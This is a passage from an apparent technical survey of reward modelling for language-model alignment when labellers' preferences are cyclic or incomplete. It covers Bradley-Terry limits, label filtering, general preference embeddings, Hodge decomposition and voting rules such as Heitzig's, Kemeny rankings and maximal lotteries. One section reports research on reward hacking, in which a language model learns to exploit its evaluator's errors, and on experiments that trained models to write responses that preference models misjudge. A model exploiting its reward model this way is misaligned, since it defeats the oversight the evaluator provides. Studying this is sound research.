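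For other cycles, the paper proves a lower bound on the agreement cost of scores that make no prediction more extreme than *P*_φ. If *C* is the sum of the log odds around three responses and κ is the smallest value of *P*_φ(1 − *P*_φ) among their pairs, the agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average of κ*C*². The bound isn't tight, since in the 2/3 cycle it is about a third of the actual agreement cost.

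The experiments used synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). The researchers converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise win rates and represented the items with two ready-made text encoders. As they increased the embedding's size, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three real datasets. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The paper plots the losses but doesn't give their values. One person's ratings or ranking can't contain a cycle, so any cycles in Jester and Sushi come from pooling different people's preferences.

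The paper concludes that both very small and very large embeddings can be suboptimal, but its theory assumes that each larger embedding keeps all the information in the smaller one. Any score that is possible with the smaller embedding is then also possible with the larger one, which can ignore the additional features. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise as the embedding grows, even though the agreement cost does. If the total rises, the cause must be imperfect fitting or an additional restriction on the scores, such as the one in the theorem. Richer embeddings could still do worse on new data by overfitting, but the experiments on real data didn't test this because they measured loss on the full datasets. The split is useful for diagnosing why a reward model fits badly, but it isn't a reason to make the embedding coarser.

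### Linear scores can violate unanimity

When each response has its own score, coverage is equal and rankings are complete, a response *y* that every labeller prefers to *y′* has the higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this unanimity property can fail for linear scores, which are weighted sums of fixed features.

Their proof uses near-copies of responses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that one value in the proof is wrong but easy to correct. In a simplified and corrected version, poems have two features, rhyme and wit. Two thirds of the labellers give rhyme a weight of 1 and wit a weight of 4. The other third give rhyme a weight of −1 and wit a weight of 0.

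| Poem | Rhyme | Wit | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.52 |
| *c′* | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.0005 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, but the fitted reward model gives *c* the higher score. The best-fitting weights are about 0.35 for rhyme and 0.17 for wit, and they depend almost entirely on the comparisons with *a* and *b*, where labellers disagree. The comparison of *c′* with *c* has little influence because the two are similar. If *c′* had its own score, not computed from these weights, fitting would raise it above *c*.

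Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on these labels follows the majority ranking whenever linear scores can produce it. But no linear rule that uses only the majority winners can guarantee that it will respect every unanimous preference. When linear scores can't satisfy every majority, the rule must violate at least one, and the majority winners don't include the information needed to distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow one.

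More flexible scores can fail too. In 2026, Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree *d* needs *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A large enough model could therefore avoid the failure on any one set of responses, but a real reward model has to score responses to thousands of prompts with the same parameters.

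Changing the data can restore unanimity for linear scores. Comparisons between very different responses, or along common directions in the feature space, have the most influence on the fit. If the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, then under some further assumptions the fitted scores respect unanimity, though they may still depart from the majority ranking. A developer can choose which pairs labellers see, but can't easily produce texts whose differences are so uniform.

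These counterexamples show that violations are possible but don't show that they are common, and the wrongly ordered responses can be almost identical. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real data. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majorities as the cycles allow. Their definitions assume that every labeller has ranked every response. A new response has no correction, so they also designed a method that reduces the violations that linear scores produce without corrections. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, this method produced 16 per cent fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fitting.

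## Should a model treat cycles as errors or represent them?

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a developer who finds one can change either the labels or the model. Most work on noisy feedback changes the labels, assuming that they imperfectly reflect a consistent preference. Less work replaces the single score with a model that can represent a cycle. Researchers using both approaches report better benchmark results, but mostly on benchmarks where a cycle can't occur.

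### Filtering and correcting labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. People first verified a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human verdicts as examples. Automatic filters checked the tens of millions that remained. One filter kept a label only if it agreed with a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model so far.

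Their ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3.

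By the standard of these benchmarks, many of the original labels were wrong. The gold filter removes cycles even though each check covers only one pair. If a label agrees with a reward model, its winner has a higher score than its loser, and scores can't fall at every step of a cycle and return to where they started. At least one label in any cycle therefore fails the check, and reversing every failed label turns the cycle into a ranking. The filter does this whether the labeller misclicked or has a settled cyclic preference. Liu and colleagues put all the comparisons originally labelled by people into the first stage, so the automatic filters mostly overruled machine-generated labels.

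Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build the mistakes into the training loss. They assume that a labeller has an intended preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that some outside factor may then flip the answer. If Δ is the difference in scores and ε the chance of a flip, the recorded label favours *y* with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

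The chance of a flip, ε, varies from pair to pair, and the algorithm estimates it from features of the pair while training the language model. A label with ε near 1/2 gives almost no information about the intended preference, so it has little influence on training.

The developer needs some such extra information because a cycle doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a labeller has a ranking of three poems, with all six rankings equally likely beforehand, and has a 20 per cent chance of answering wrongly on each pair. If the answers form a cycle, each has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Reversing one at random removes the cycle but raises the expected number of wrong answers from 1.2 to 1.4. Knowing which two poems were closest in quality, for example, would help the developer choose which answer to reverse.

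The flip model can also be tested if every ε is below 1/2. The equation then gives P − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(σ(Δ) − 1/2), so flips shrink a majority but never reverse it. They can produce cycles in a small sample of labels, but not in the long-run win rates. If a cycle persists as labels accumulate, either most people misjudge certain pairs or the labels don't come from a single ranking.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues address disagreement between labellers. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, estimates how reliable each labeller is, infers a "true" label for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs on which labellers agree. They report better results than widely used RLHF methods.

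A method that judges labellers' reliability by their agreement with others can go badly wrong when there is no true ranking. In the Condorcet paradox, every labeller agrees with the majority on two pairs out of three, so each looks 67 per cent reliable despite being consistent. If a labeller with the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* joins them, that person agrees with the majority on all three pairs and looks like the most reliable labeller in the group.

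### An embedding that can hold a cycle

A general preference model predicts the winner of a pair directly. The simplest kind takes both responses as one input. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among *K* responses requires *K*(*K* − 1)/2 runs, and its prediction may change when the two responses swap places.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems by processing each response once and giving it a short embedding. In the smallest version, response *y* gets two numbers, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the strength of the preference for *y* over *y′* is

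$$s(y,y') = \lambda\,\big(v_1 v_2' - v_2 v_1'\big), \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big),$$

where λ is a positive scale that depends on the prompt. Swapping the responses changes the sign of *s*, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Mathematicians call a function with this property skew-symmetric. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which *v*₁ is the score, *v*₂ is 1 and λ is 1, since *s* is then *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*). *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to older work in utility theory, which used skew-symmetric functions to allow for cyclic preferences.

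The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives every embedding a length of 1, so a two-number embedding places each response on a circle, and *s* is λ times the sine of the angle from *y* to *y′*. If *a* is at 0 degrees, *b* at 120 and *c* at 240, the angle from each poem to the next is 120 degrees, which has a sine of about 0.87. With λ = 1, the model predicts that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each 70 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would predict 50 per cent for all three.

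Longer embeddings add more circles, each with its own λ, and the model sums their strengths. With 2*n* numbers per response, the model can match any pattern of strengths among *n* responses.

One circle can't represent a fairly ordinary pattern in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. A response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all lie within the same half of the circle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that two circles are enough. They also state that, for any fixed number of circles, some cycle can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members. However, their proof assumes that the positions of the cycle's members are fixed in advance, and their own two-circle construction works for a cycle of any length.

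They propose a hybrid model, which adds an ordinary score difference to the circular part:

$$s(y,y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{score part}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{circle}}(y,y')}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

The circular part is bounded, so a response with a high enough score wins whatever its position on the circle.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its model on the artificial cycles described earlier, which were made by switching criteria between pairs. The general model got every pair right, while the Bradley-Terry model got 50 to 63 per cent right. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but no set of scores can get more than two of the three pairs right in a cycle of three. The test pairs also came from the same small datasets as the training pairs. The experiment shows that the embedding can represent cycles, which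 the mathematics had already established, but it does not measure how many cycles people have.

The table shows average scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, two standard tests of reward models. The original figures come from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. The retrained figures come from Huang and colleagues, who trained all three types of model on the same data. Each figure is for the best embedding size tested.

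| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | General | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, original | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B, retrained | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, original | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B, retrained | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B, retrained | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B, retrained | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

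On the smaller base model, the general model's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 7.4 points to 1.2, mainly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model was much better. One possible reason is a temperature setting that sharpens the predictions. Huang and colleagues applied it to every model, while *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* lists it only for the general model.

The remaining gains are unlikely to come from representing cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it can pick the best of four. A model could answer every one of these questions correctly by giving each response a suitable score. A general model may learn better scores because it can store cyclic training labels separately, but checking this would require counting the cycles in the training data.

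The hybrid model's lead is also small compared with the effect of incidental design choices. Removing one component of the hybrid at a time changed its average score on RewardBench 2 by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Huang and colleagues highlight its result on prompts with several equally good answers, where the hybrid with the larger base model scored 74.5 per cent and both rivals scored 73.5 per cent, a difference of one item out of 102.

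Results from training language models with these preference models are also mixed. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, three rounds of training with the smaller general preference model gave a win rate of 45.6 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 42.1 per cent for the smaller Bradley-Terry model. But the general model's responses were 17 per cent longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 36.1 per cent compared with 40.0. Huang and colleagues' hybrid led on the length-corrected measure, by 44.8 per cent to 40.1. Its training schedule gave the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score part's weight never fell below 1.5. In a separate test, schedules that emphasised the cyclic part did worse than giving both parts equal weight.

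### How to measure the cyclic share

A developer does not need to train a general model to measure how much of a dataset is not captured by scores. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, 2011) describes a method that gives each compared pair a strength, such as the log odds that one response beats the other, and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to those strengths. The remainder is cyclic. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total.

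Suppose *a* is preferred to *b* with strength 2 (88 per cent of the time), *b* is preferred to *c* with strength 1 (73 per cent), and *a* and *c* are preferred equally often. When the data cover every pair equally, each response's score is its average strength against all three responses, counting 0 against itself. So *a* scores 2/3, and *b* and *c* each score −1/3.

| Pair | Strength | Score part | Cyclic part |
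|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* over *c* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *c* over *a* | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The cyclic part is 3/5 of the squared total, even though these majorities don't form a cycle. This share measures how far the strengths are from adding up along a chain, which is a stricter requirement than transitivity, so a developer can't read it as the share of labellers, or of triads, with cycles.

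The cyclic share also depends on how the developer measures strength. A single label has infinite log odds, so a developer might record a win as 1 and a loss as −1 instead. One labeller's consistent ranking of nine responses then has a cyclic share of 26 per cent, because every win has the same strength but the differences between scores can't all be equal. Noise also inflates the share. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and the scores account for only 9 of the 45 dimensions, so if the strengths were pure noise of equal size, about 80 per cent of the squared total would be cyclic on average.

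Missing pairs can hide the cyclic part completely. If nobody had compared *a* with *c* in the example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would fit the other two strengths perfectly, and the cyclic share would be 0. The scores would imply that *a* beats *c* with strength 3, although the true strength is 0. If the developer instead filled in the missing pair as a tie, the cyclic share would be 3/5 whatever people thought of *a* and *c*.

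If *m* compared pairs connect *n* responses, the cyclic part has *m* − *n* + 1 dimensions. For ten responses, that is 36 when every pair is compared and 0 when only nine pairs are compared and they connect all ten. It is also 0 for a single best-of-four choice.

Missing comparisons can also leave a cycle that can't be traced to a triad. Suppose labellers compare four poems only in the pairs *a*–*b*, *b*–*c*, *c*–*d* and *d*–*a*, and prefer the first of each pair with equal strength. These preferences are entirely cyclic, but no three poems have all been compared with each other. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of remainder harmonic, and it can't occur when every pair has been compared.

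Huang and colleagues' hybrid uses a continuous version of the same split, but its circular part isn't a reliable measure of the cyclic share. The split requires the embeddings to average zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the circular part may include some of what belongs in the scores.

### What does the flexibility cost?

For ten responses, a score model has only 9 score differences to estimate, while an unrestricted preference model has 45 separate pair values. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) shows how this affects estimation error, using a toy example with *K* responses and *n* labels for every pair. The true win rates in the example come from scores: P(*y* ≻ *y′*) = 1/2 + *r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*). One estimator uses each pair's observed win rate, and the other averages each response's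 results to estimate its score. Both are unbiased, but the pair-by-pair estimator's upper bound on the largest error is greater by a factor of order √*K*.

With ten responses and 100 labels per pair, the bounds at 95 per cent confidence are about 19 percentage points when each pair is estimated separately and 10 when scores are used. For a pair of similar quality, the pair-by-pair estimator needs five times as many labels to be as precise, which is also the ratio of the 45 pairs to the 9 free scores. Formenti and colleagues connect this to reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit its evaluator's errors, and larger errors give it more to exploit.

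They call the argument heuristic, and it compares upper bounds in the case that favours scores most. When preferences are cyclic, scores have an error that no amount of data removes. For three responses in a cycle with win rates of 2/3, the pair-by-pair estimator has the smaller average squared error once there are three labels per pair. For a cycle with win rates of 55 per cent, it needs more than 33 labels per pair. With four labels per pair, a general model could therefore estimate a strong cycle better than scores do, but would probably estimate a weak one worse.

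The count of 45 also overstates the freedom of the small embeddings that people use in practice. A model that places ten responses on one circle has ten free parameters, nine angles between neighbours and one overall scale. That is about as many as Bradley-Terry, which places the responses on a line.

The main experiments by Formenti and colleagues do show that a language model can be trained to write responses that preference models misjudge. They trained two language models to write pairs of responses on which five preference models disagreed. The share of pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong average verdict rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent, taking another AI model's judgments as correct. All five preference models used an embedding like the one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. The experiments included no Bradley-Terry model for comparison, so they can't show whether general preference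 models are easier to exploit.

### A model of the pool or of each person?

Papers on general preference models often cite Tversky's gamblers as a reason to expect cycles. But these models usually train on pooled comparisons, so they can learn cycles in the pooled data but not in any individual's preferences. In the example with three points on a circle, a scale of λ = 0.8 gives three win rates of 2/3, the same as in the Condorcet paradox. A larger λ pushes the sum of the rates above 2, the maximum for a population of transitive rankings, and the model allows this.

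A developer who keeps the labellers' names has other options. A mixture model divides people into a few types, each with its own reward function, and uses a person's answers to estimate which type they belong to. A low-rank model gives each person a personal blend of a few shared reward functions. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses one to build a "jury" of personal reward models that vote on a language model's candidate responses. Labeller *i*'s reward is

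$$R_i(y) = w_{i1} V_1(y) + w_{i2} V_2(y) + \cdots + w_{iK} V_K(y),$$

where everyone shares the functions *V* and each person has their own weights *w*. Once the shared functions are in place, adding a new person means estimating only *K* weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. Freedman also allows negative weights, so that one person can dislike what another values.

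Two shared functions are enough to reproduce the Condorcet paradox even when no individual has cyclic preferences. In this example, the three poems are at the same points as before, with (*V*₁, *V*₂) equal to (1, 0) for *a*, (−0.5, 0.87) for *b* and (−0.5, −0.87) for *c*.

| Labeller's weights | Reward of *a* | Reward of *b* | Reward of *c* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | *abc* |
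| (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | *bca* |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | *cab* |

The skew-symmetric model represents these three points as a cycle, while the low-rank model represents them as the tastes of three consistent people. Both can fit the pooled win rates. Only the low-rank model can explain why a person who chose *a* over *b* usually chose either *b* over *c* or *c* over *a*, but not both.

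However, personal reward models usually assume that each labeller is consistent. Freedman fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry model, so every juror ranks all the candidates, including ones the corresponding labeller never saw. This fills every gap in the profile and rules out individual cycles. If a labeller's only answers are *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, the best-fitting weights in the example are zero, and the model represents this person as indifferent between the poems. A developer could also add a cyclic term for each labeller, but estimating it would require complete triads from the same person.

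### When may a developer correct a labeller's cycle?

A developer who knows that a labeller's cycle is settled must still decide whether to keep it, and that depends on what the labeller's answers are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of their purpose, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, labellers stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every pair themselves, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. If the designers have a ranking in mind, a labeller whose judgments form a cycle has failed to reproduce it, and the designers can correct the cycle without consulting anyone.

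When labels are treated as evidence, they give designers a reason to believe something. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views. If labellers are judging a factual matter, such as which of three answers about income tax contains the fewest errors, the answers can be ranked by error count, so a cycle means that at least one comparison is wrong. Weighting labellers by reliability makes sense in this case.

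Treating cycles as errors makes less sense when the developer wants to know what a community thinks. A labeller who belongs to a representative sample is part of what the developer is measuring, so deleting their cycle distorts the measurement. Other labellers report on what people in general think, and for them a cycle may be the correct answer. If the population is the one in the Condorcet paradox and the question is "Which would most people prefer?", the right answers are *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, and a labeller who gave a ranking without a cycle would get at least one of them wrong.

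On the authority view, labellers have some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not their answers track a correct one. Coyne doubts that a lone labeller has this right, but thinks that a random or representative group can acquire it if the designers consent. A developer who reverses one of these labellers' answers because it completes a cycle is overruling a voter. The developer could instead show the labeller the three answers and ask whether they want to change any, or adopt a voting rule that accepts cyclic ballots. Giving less weight to people who disagree with the rest would be hard to justify, because members of a representative group have no reason to agree.

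All three accounts allow a developer to correct a misclick, since this restores the answer the labeller meant to give. But inferring a misclick from a cycle requires assuming that the labeller's real preferences form a ranking. Under the authority account, the developer isn't entitled to assume this, and the labeller's answer to the same question a second time would be much better evidence of a misclick.

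Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into separate questions and deciding for each whether to treat cycles as errors or represent them. For the goldfish poems, a developer could ask which poem follows the prompt more closely and correct any cycles in the answers, then ask which poem people like better and leave any cycles in those answers uncorrected.

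## How can a group choice be made from incomplete and cyclic individual preferences?

A developer who leaves labellers' cycles in the data must still choose a response, or a mixture of responses, for each prompt. Some voting rules can take missing comparisons and cycles as they are, but most of these rules were designed for voters who have considered every pair.

### Arrow's theorem without complete preferences

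Arrow's theorem assumes that individuals have complete rankings, but its impossibility result extends to profiles with gaps and cycles if the group's preference must still be a complete ranking. A rule that accepts every generalised profile must also handle profiles of complete rankings, and Arrow's proof applies to those unchanged. Cycles add a further problem, because if every labeller reports *a* ≻ *b*, *b* ≻ *c* and *c* ≻ *a*, a rule that follows unanimous preferences has to return the same cycle, which isn't a ranking.

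One option is to let the group's preference be incomplete too, ranking *x* above *y* if and only if every labeller does. This rule respects unanimity, treats each pair separately and has no dictator, and its result is transitive whenever the individual preferences are. But any labeller can block any preference, so a group of 40 would rank few pairs.

Pini and colleagues proved in 2009 that an Arrow-type result returns if preferences must have a best or a worst element. *Graph Aggregation* derives such results for many kinds of relation. It shows that some conditions allow only oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of a fixed set accepts, and that slightly stronger conditions allow only dictatorships.

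An example with three poems illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the group respects unanimity, always has transitive preferences, decides whether to rank *x* above *y* based only on which people do, and never ranks *x* above *y* if nobody does. A set of people is winning for a pair if the group ranks *x* above *y* when exactly those people do.

1. A set *C* that is winning for *a* over *b* is also winning for *a* over *c*. Let the members of *C* rank the poems *abc* and everyone else *bca*. The group puts *a* above *b* because of *C*, and *b* above *c* because everybody does, so by transitivity it puts *a* above *c*. Only *C* ranks them that way. Similar steps reach every other pair.
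2. If *C* and *D* are both winning, so is their overlap. Let *C* rank *a* above *b* and *D* rank *b* above *c*, and arrange the other preferences so that only people in both sets rank *a* above *c*. Transitivity again puts *a* above *c*.
3. There is therefore a smallest winning set, which lies inside all the others and has at least one member. Adding people to a winning set never stops it from winning, by an argument like the first one. So the group ranks *x* above *y* exactly when everyone in the smallest set does, and these people are the oligarchs.
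4. Suppose there are two oligarchs, one with the ranking *abc* and the other with *cba*. They agree on no pair, so the group has no preferences, and no best or worst poem. If the group must have one, there can be only one oligarch, who is a dictator.

A reward model always ranks some response highest, so it can't avoid the problem by leaving pairs unranked. Instead, it gives up treating each pair separately, because the fitted scores of *a* and *b* depend on how each did against *c*.

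### Heitzig's rules

Heitzig's rules return the acceptable options from any available set, without having to rank them. If there are several, the group can draw lots.

Suppose a majority prefers *y* to *x* and argues that *x* is therefore unacceptable. Heitzig lets *x* survive if a chain of equally strong majorities leads from *x* back to *y*, a condition he calls immunity. He reasons that if the argument against *x* counts, so should the others in the cycle, and together they would exclude every option in it. The majority would also gain little from its argument, since *y* is in no better position than *x*. Strong immunity also requires such a chain back to *y* when *y* is preferred to *x* only through a chain of majorities, not directly.

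The rule applies strong immunity at every threshold from just over half up to unanimity. Suppose *a* beats *b* with 60 per cent, *b* beats *c* with 70 and *c* beats *a* with 55. At thresholds up to 55 per cent all three arguments stand, and each poem can answer the one against it. Between 55 and 60 per cent the argument against *a* disappears, leaving *b* and *c* with no answer to the arguments against them. Only *a* survives at every threshold. Heitzig proves that at least one option always does, and that a computer can find the survivors quickly. (On complete rankings, these are the winners under the Schulze method, which the Debian software project uses in its elections.)

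Heitzig applies the same qualification to unanimity, excluding *y* when everyone prefers *x* to it unless a chain of unanimous preferences leads from *y* back to *x*. If all the labellers share a cycle over the three poems, all three stay acceptable. He doubts a stronger principle that would exclude *y* when one person prefers *x* and everyone else finds the two equal. If all but one member of a jury consider two candidates equally good, he would rather draw lots than let the remaining juror decide.

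The outcome depends heavily on the definition of a majority. Heitzig lists ten, which differ in whom they count and how they treat ties. When labellers can't report ties, five of the ten reduce to the pooled win rate. In the earlier example with three labellers and four responses, these five make *a* the only acceptable response. If a majority instead requires at least two of the three labellers, both *a* and *d* are acceptable, because only labeller 1 ever compared *d* with *a* or *b*. This stricter definition treats labellers who were never asked as if they had declined to support *a*.

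In a dataset like MultiPref, where 4 of 227 labellers see each pair of responses, a majority of all labellers can never prefer one response to another. Heitzig suggests letting minorities make arguments too when many people are undecided. Four labellers could then exclude a response unless a chain of equally large minorities counters their argument.

He also shows that, under several of his definitions, the probability that exactly one option is acceptable approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, because two majorities are then unlikely to be the same size. With four answers per pair, a majority can only be three to one or four to zero, so majorities of equal size will be common.

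Another of Heitzig's conditions deals with near-copies. If customers of a video shop pick a genre first and then a film, the result should be the same as if they had chosen among all the films at once, provided that each customer compares all the films in a genre with any given outside film in the same way. He shows how to modify many of his rules to meet this condition. Five versions of one poem would then not change the outcome if each labeller had the same answers, and the same gaps, for all five when compared with other poems, but this will rarely happen with sparse feedback.

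### Approval voting for people with cycles

Another approach is to resolve each person's cycles before combining preferences across people. In approval voting, people approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Someone with cyclic preferences has no obvious way to separate the options they approve from the rest, so *Approval Voting with Intransitive Preferences* (Yang, 2017) treats each person's comparisons as a tournament and assumes that they approve its winners.

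Yang considers three definitions of a winner. The top cycle is the smallest set of options that all beat everything outside it. The Copeland set contains the options that beat the most others. The uncovered set contains the options that beat every other option, either directly or by beating a third option that beats it. A labeller who has the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a* and ranks *d* below all three approves *a*, *b* and *c* under each definition.

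Only the top-cycle version is monotonic, meaning that a winner stays a winner when voters come to prefer it to more of its rivals. Under the Copeland version, if a labeller comes to prefer *a* to *d*, *d* can lose enough victories to tie with *b*, so that *b* gains an approval and *a* doesn't.

The top-cycle version is also the only one of the three that satisfies Yang's unanimity condition. Copeland fails it in an example with a single voter, who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *d*, *c* to *a* and *d*, and *d* to *a*. Here *b* and *c* win with two victories each, although the voter prefers *a* to *b*. This failure is less damaging than it looks. Since *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, Heitzig's qualified principle does not rule out *b* for losing to *a*.

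A more serious objection to all three versions is that a labeller with an ordinary ranking approves only their first choice, since it beats everything else. If everyone is consistent, the rule becomes plurality voting and ignores each labeller's comparisons among the other responses. The labeller with the cycle above approves three poems, while a consistent labeller approves one. The method also needs every labeller to compare every pair, so it suits a small panel judging a few responses.

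### The ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons

A developer who wants a full ranking could choose one that contradicts as few recorded comparisons as possible, which voting theorists call a Kemeny ranking. The definition still works when individual preferences have gaps or cycles, because it only requires counting contradictions. In the three-labeller example, *abcd* and *abdc* each contradict 3 of the 11 comparisons, and no ranking contradicts fewer.

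Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always worked would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, traces the difficulty to the cyclic part of the vote margins, which is what remains after subtracting the best-fitting score differences. When the cyclic part is zero, sorting the responses by Borda score gives the Kemeny ranking.

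When responses are sorted into tiers, the cyclic part of the margins has no effect on which arrangement is best if there are two tiers, but it can if there are three. Suppose the margins form a pure cycle, with *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* by one vote each. With two tiers and *a* alone at the top, the vote for *a* over *b* supports the arrangement and the vote for *c* over *a* counts against it. These votes cancel, as they do for any cycle, because a cycle that leaves the top tier must return to it. With *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate tiers, in that order, two votes support the arrangement and one opposes it, while the reverse order has one in favour and two against. An arrangement that suits one cycle may then be bad for another that shares a pair with it. Zwicker proves that a fast method for three tiers would also solve a known hard problem, dividing a network's points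 into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

Choosing a group ranking this way is NP-hard even when every voter has a complete ranking, so the difficulty doesn't come from inconsistent labellers. A computer can still check all 362,880 rankings of nine responses to one prompt, but the difficulty could matter for a leaderboard of a hundred chatbots.

### What one cyclic labeller changes

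Suppose three labellers rank the poems *abc* and two rank them *bca*. The table shows the effect of adding labellers whose preferences form the cycle *a* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *a*.

| Labellers | *a* against *b* | *b* against *c* | *a* against *c* | Total wins of *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3–2 | 5–0 | 3–2 | 6, 7, 2 |
| With one cyclic labeller | 4–2 | 6–0 | 3–3 | 7, 8, 3 |
| With two cyclic labellers | 5–2 | 7–0 | 3–4 | 8, 9, 4 |

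Each cyclic labeller adds one win to every poem, so the Borda ranking stays the same. The Bradley-Terry ranking also stays the same, since all pairs still have equal numbers of answers. But the pairwise margins change. Poem *a* starts as the Condorcet winner, ties with *c* after one cyclic labeller is added, and becomes part of a majority cycle after two.

Score-fitting therefore ranks the poems as if the cyclic labellers had not taken part. This is convenient if their cycles are mistakes, but if they aren't, it discards three real opinions per person. A cyclic labeller's answers also cancel out only when all three are recorded. If the developer never asked the first cyclic labeller about *a* and *c*, the other two answers would add one win each to *a* and *b* and none to *c*, so the labeller would look like a supporter of *a* over *c*.

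### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any single choice loses to something. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing at random, with probabilities that no other response or mixture beats on average. Write the margin between two responses as

$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y).$$

A lottery that picks each response *y* with probability *p*(*y*) is maximal if its average margin against every response *y′* is at least zero:

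$$\sum_{y} p(y)\, M(y, y') \ge 0.$$

For a cycle of three, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a*, the solution is simple. Against *a*, the lottery gains *p*(*c*)*M*(*c*, *a*) when it draws *c* and loses *p*(*b*)*M*(*a*, *b*) when it draws *b*. At the solution the two are equal, and the same holds against *b* and *c*. This gives

$$p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = M(b,c) : M(c,a) : M(a,b),$$

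so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If *a* beats *b* by 0.2 (60 per cent to 40), *b* beats *c* by 0.4 and *c* beats *a* by 0.2, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Poem *a* does well because it loses only to *c*, and a small chance of drawing *b* is enough to counter *c*.

Oddly, the formula can lower a poem's probability when the poem gains support. If more people come to prefer *b* to *c*, raising that margin from 0.4 to 0.6, the probabilities become 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the probability of *b* falls from 25 per cent to 20.

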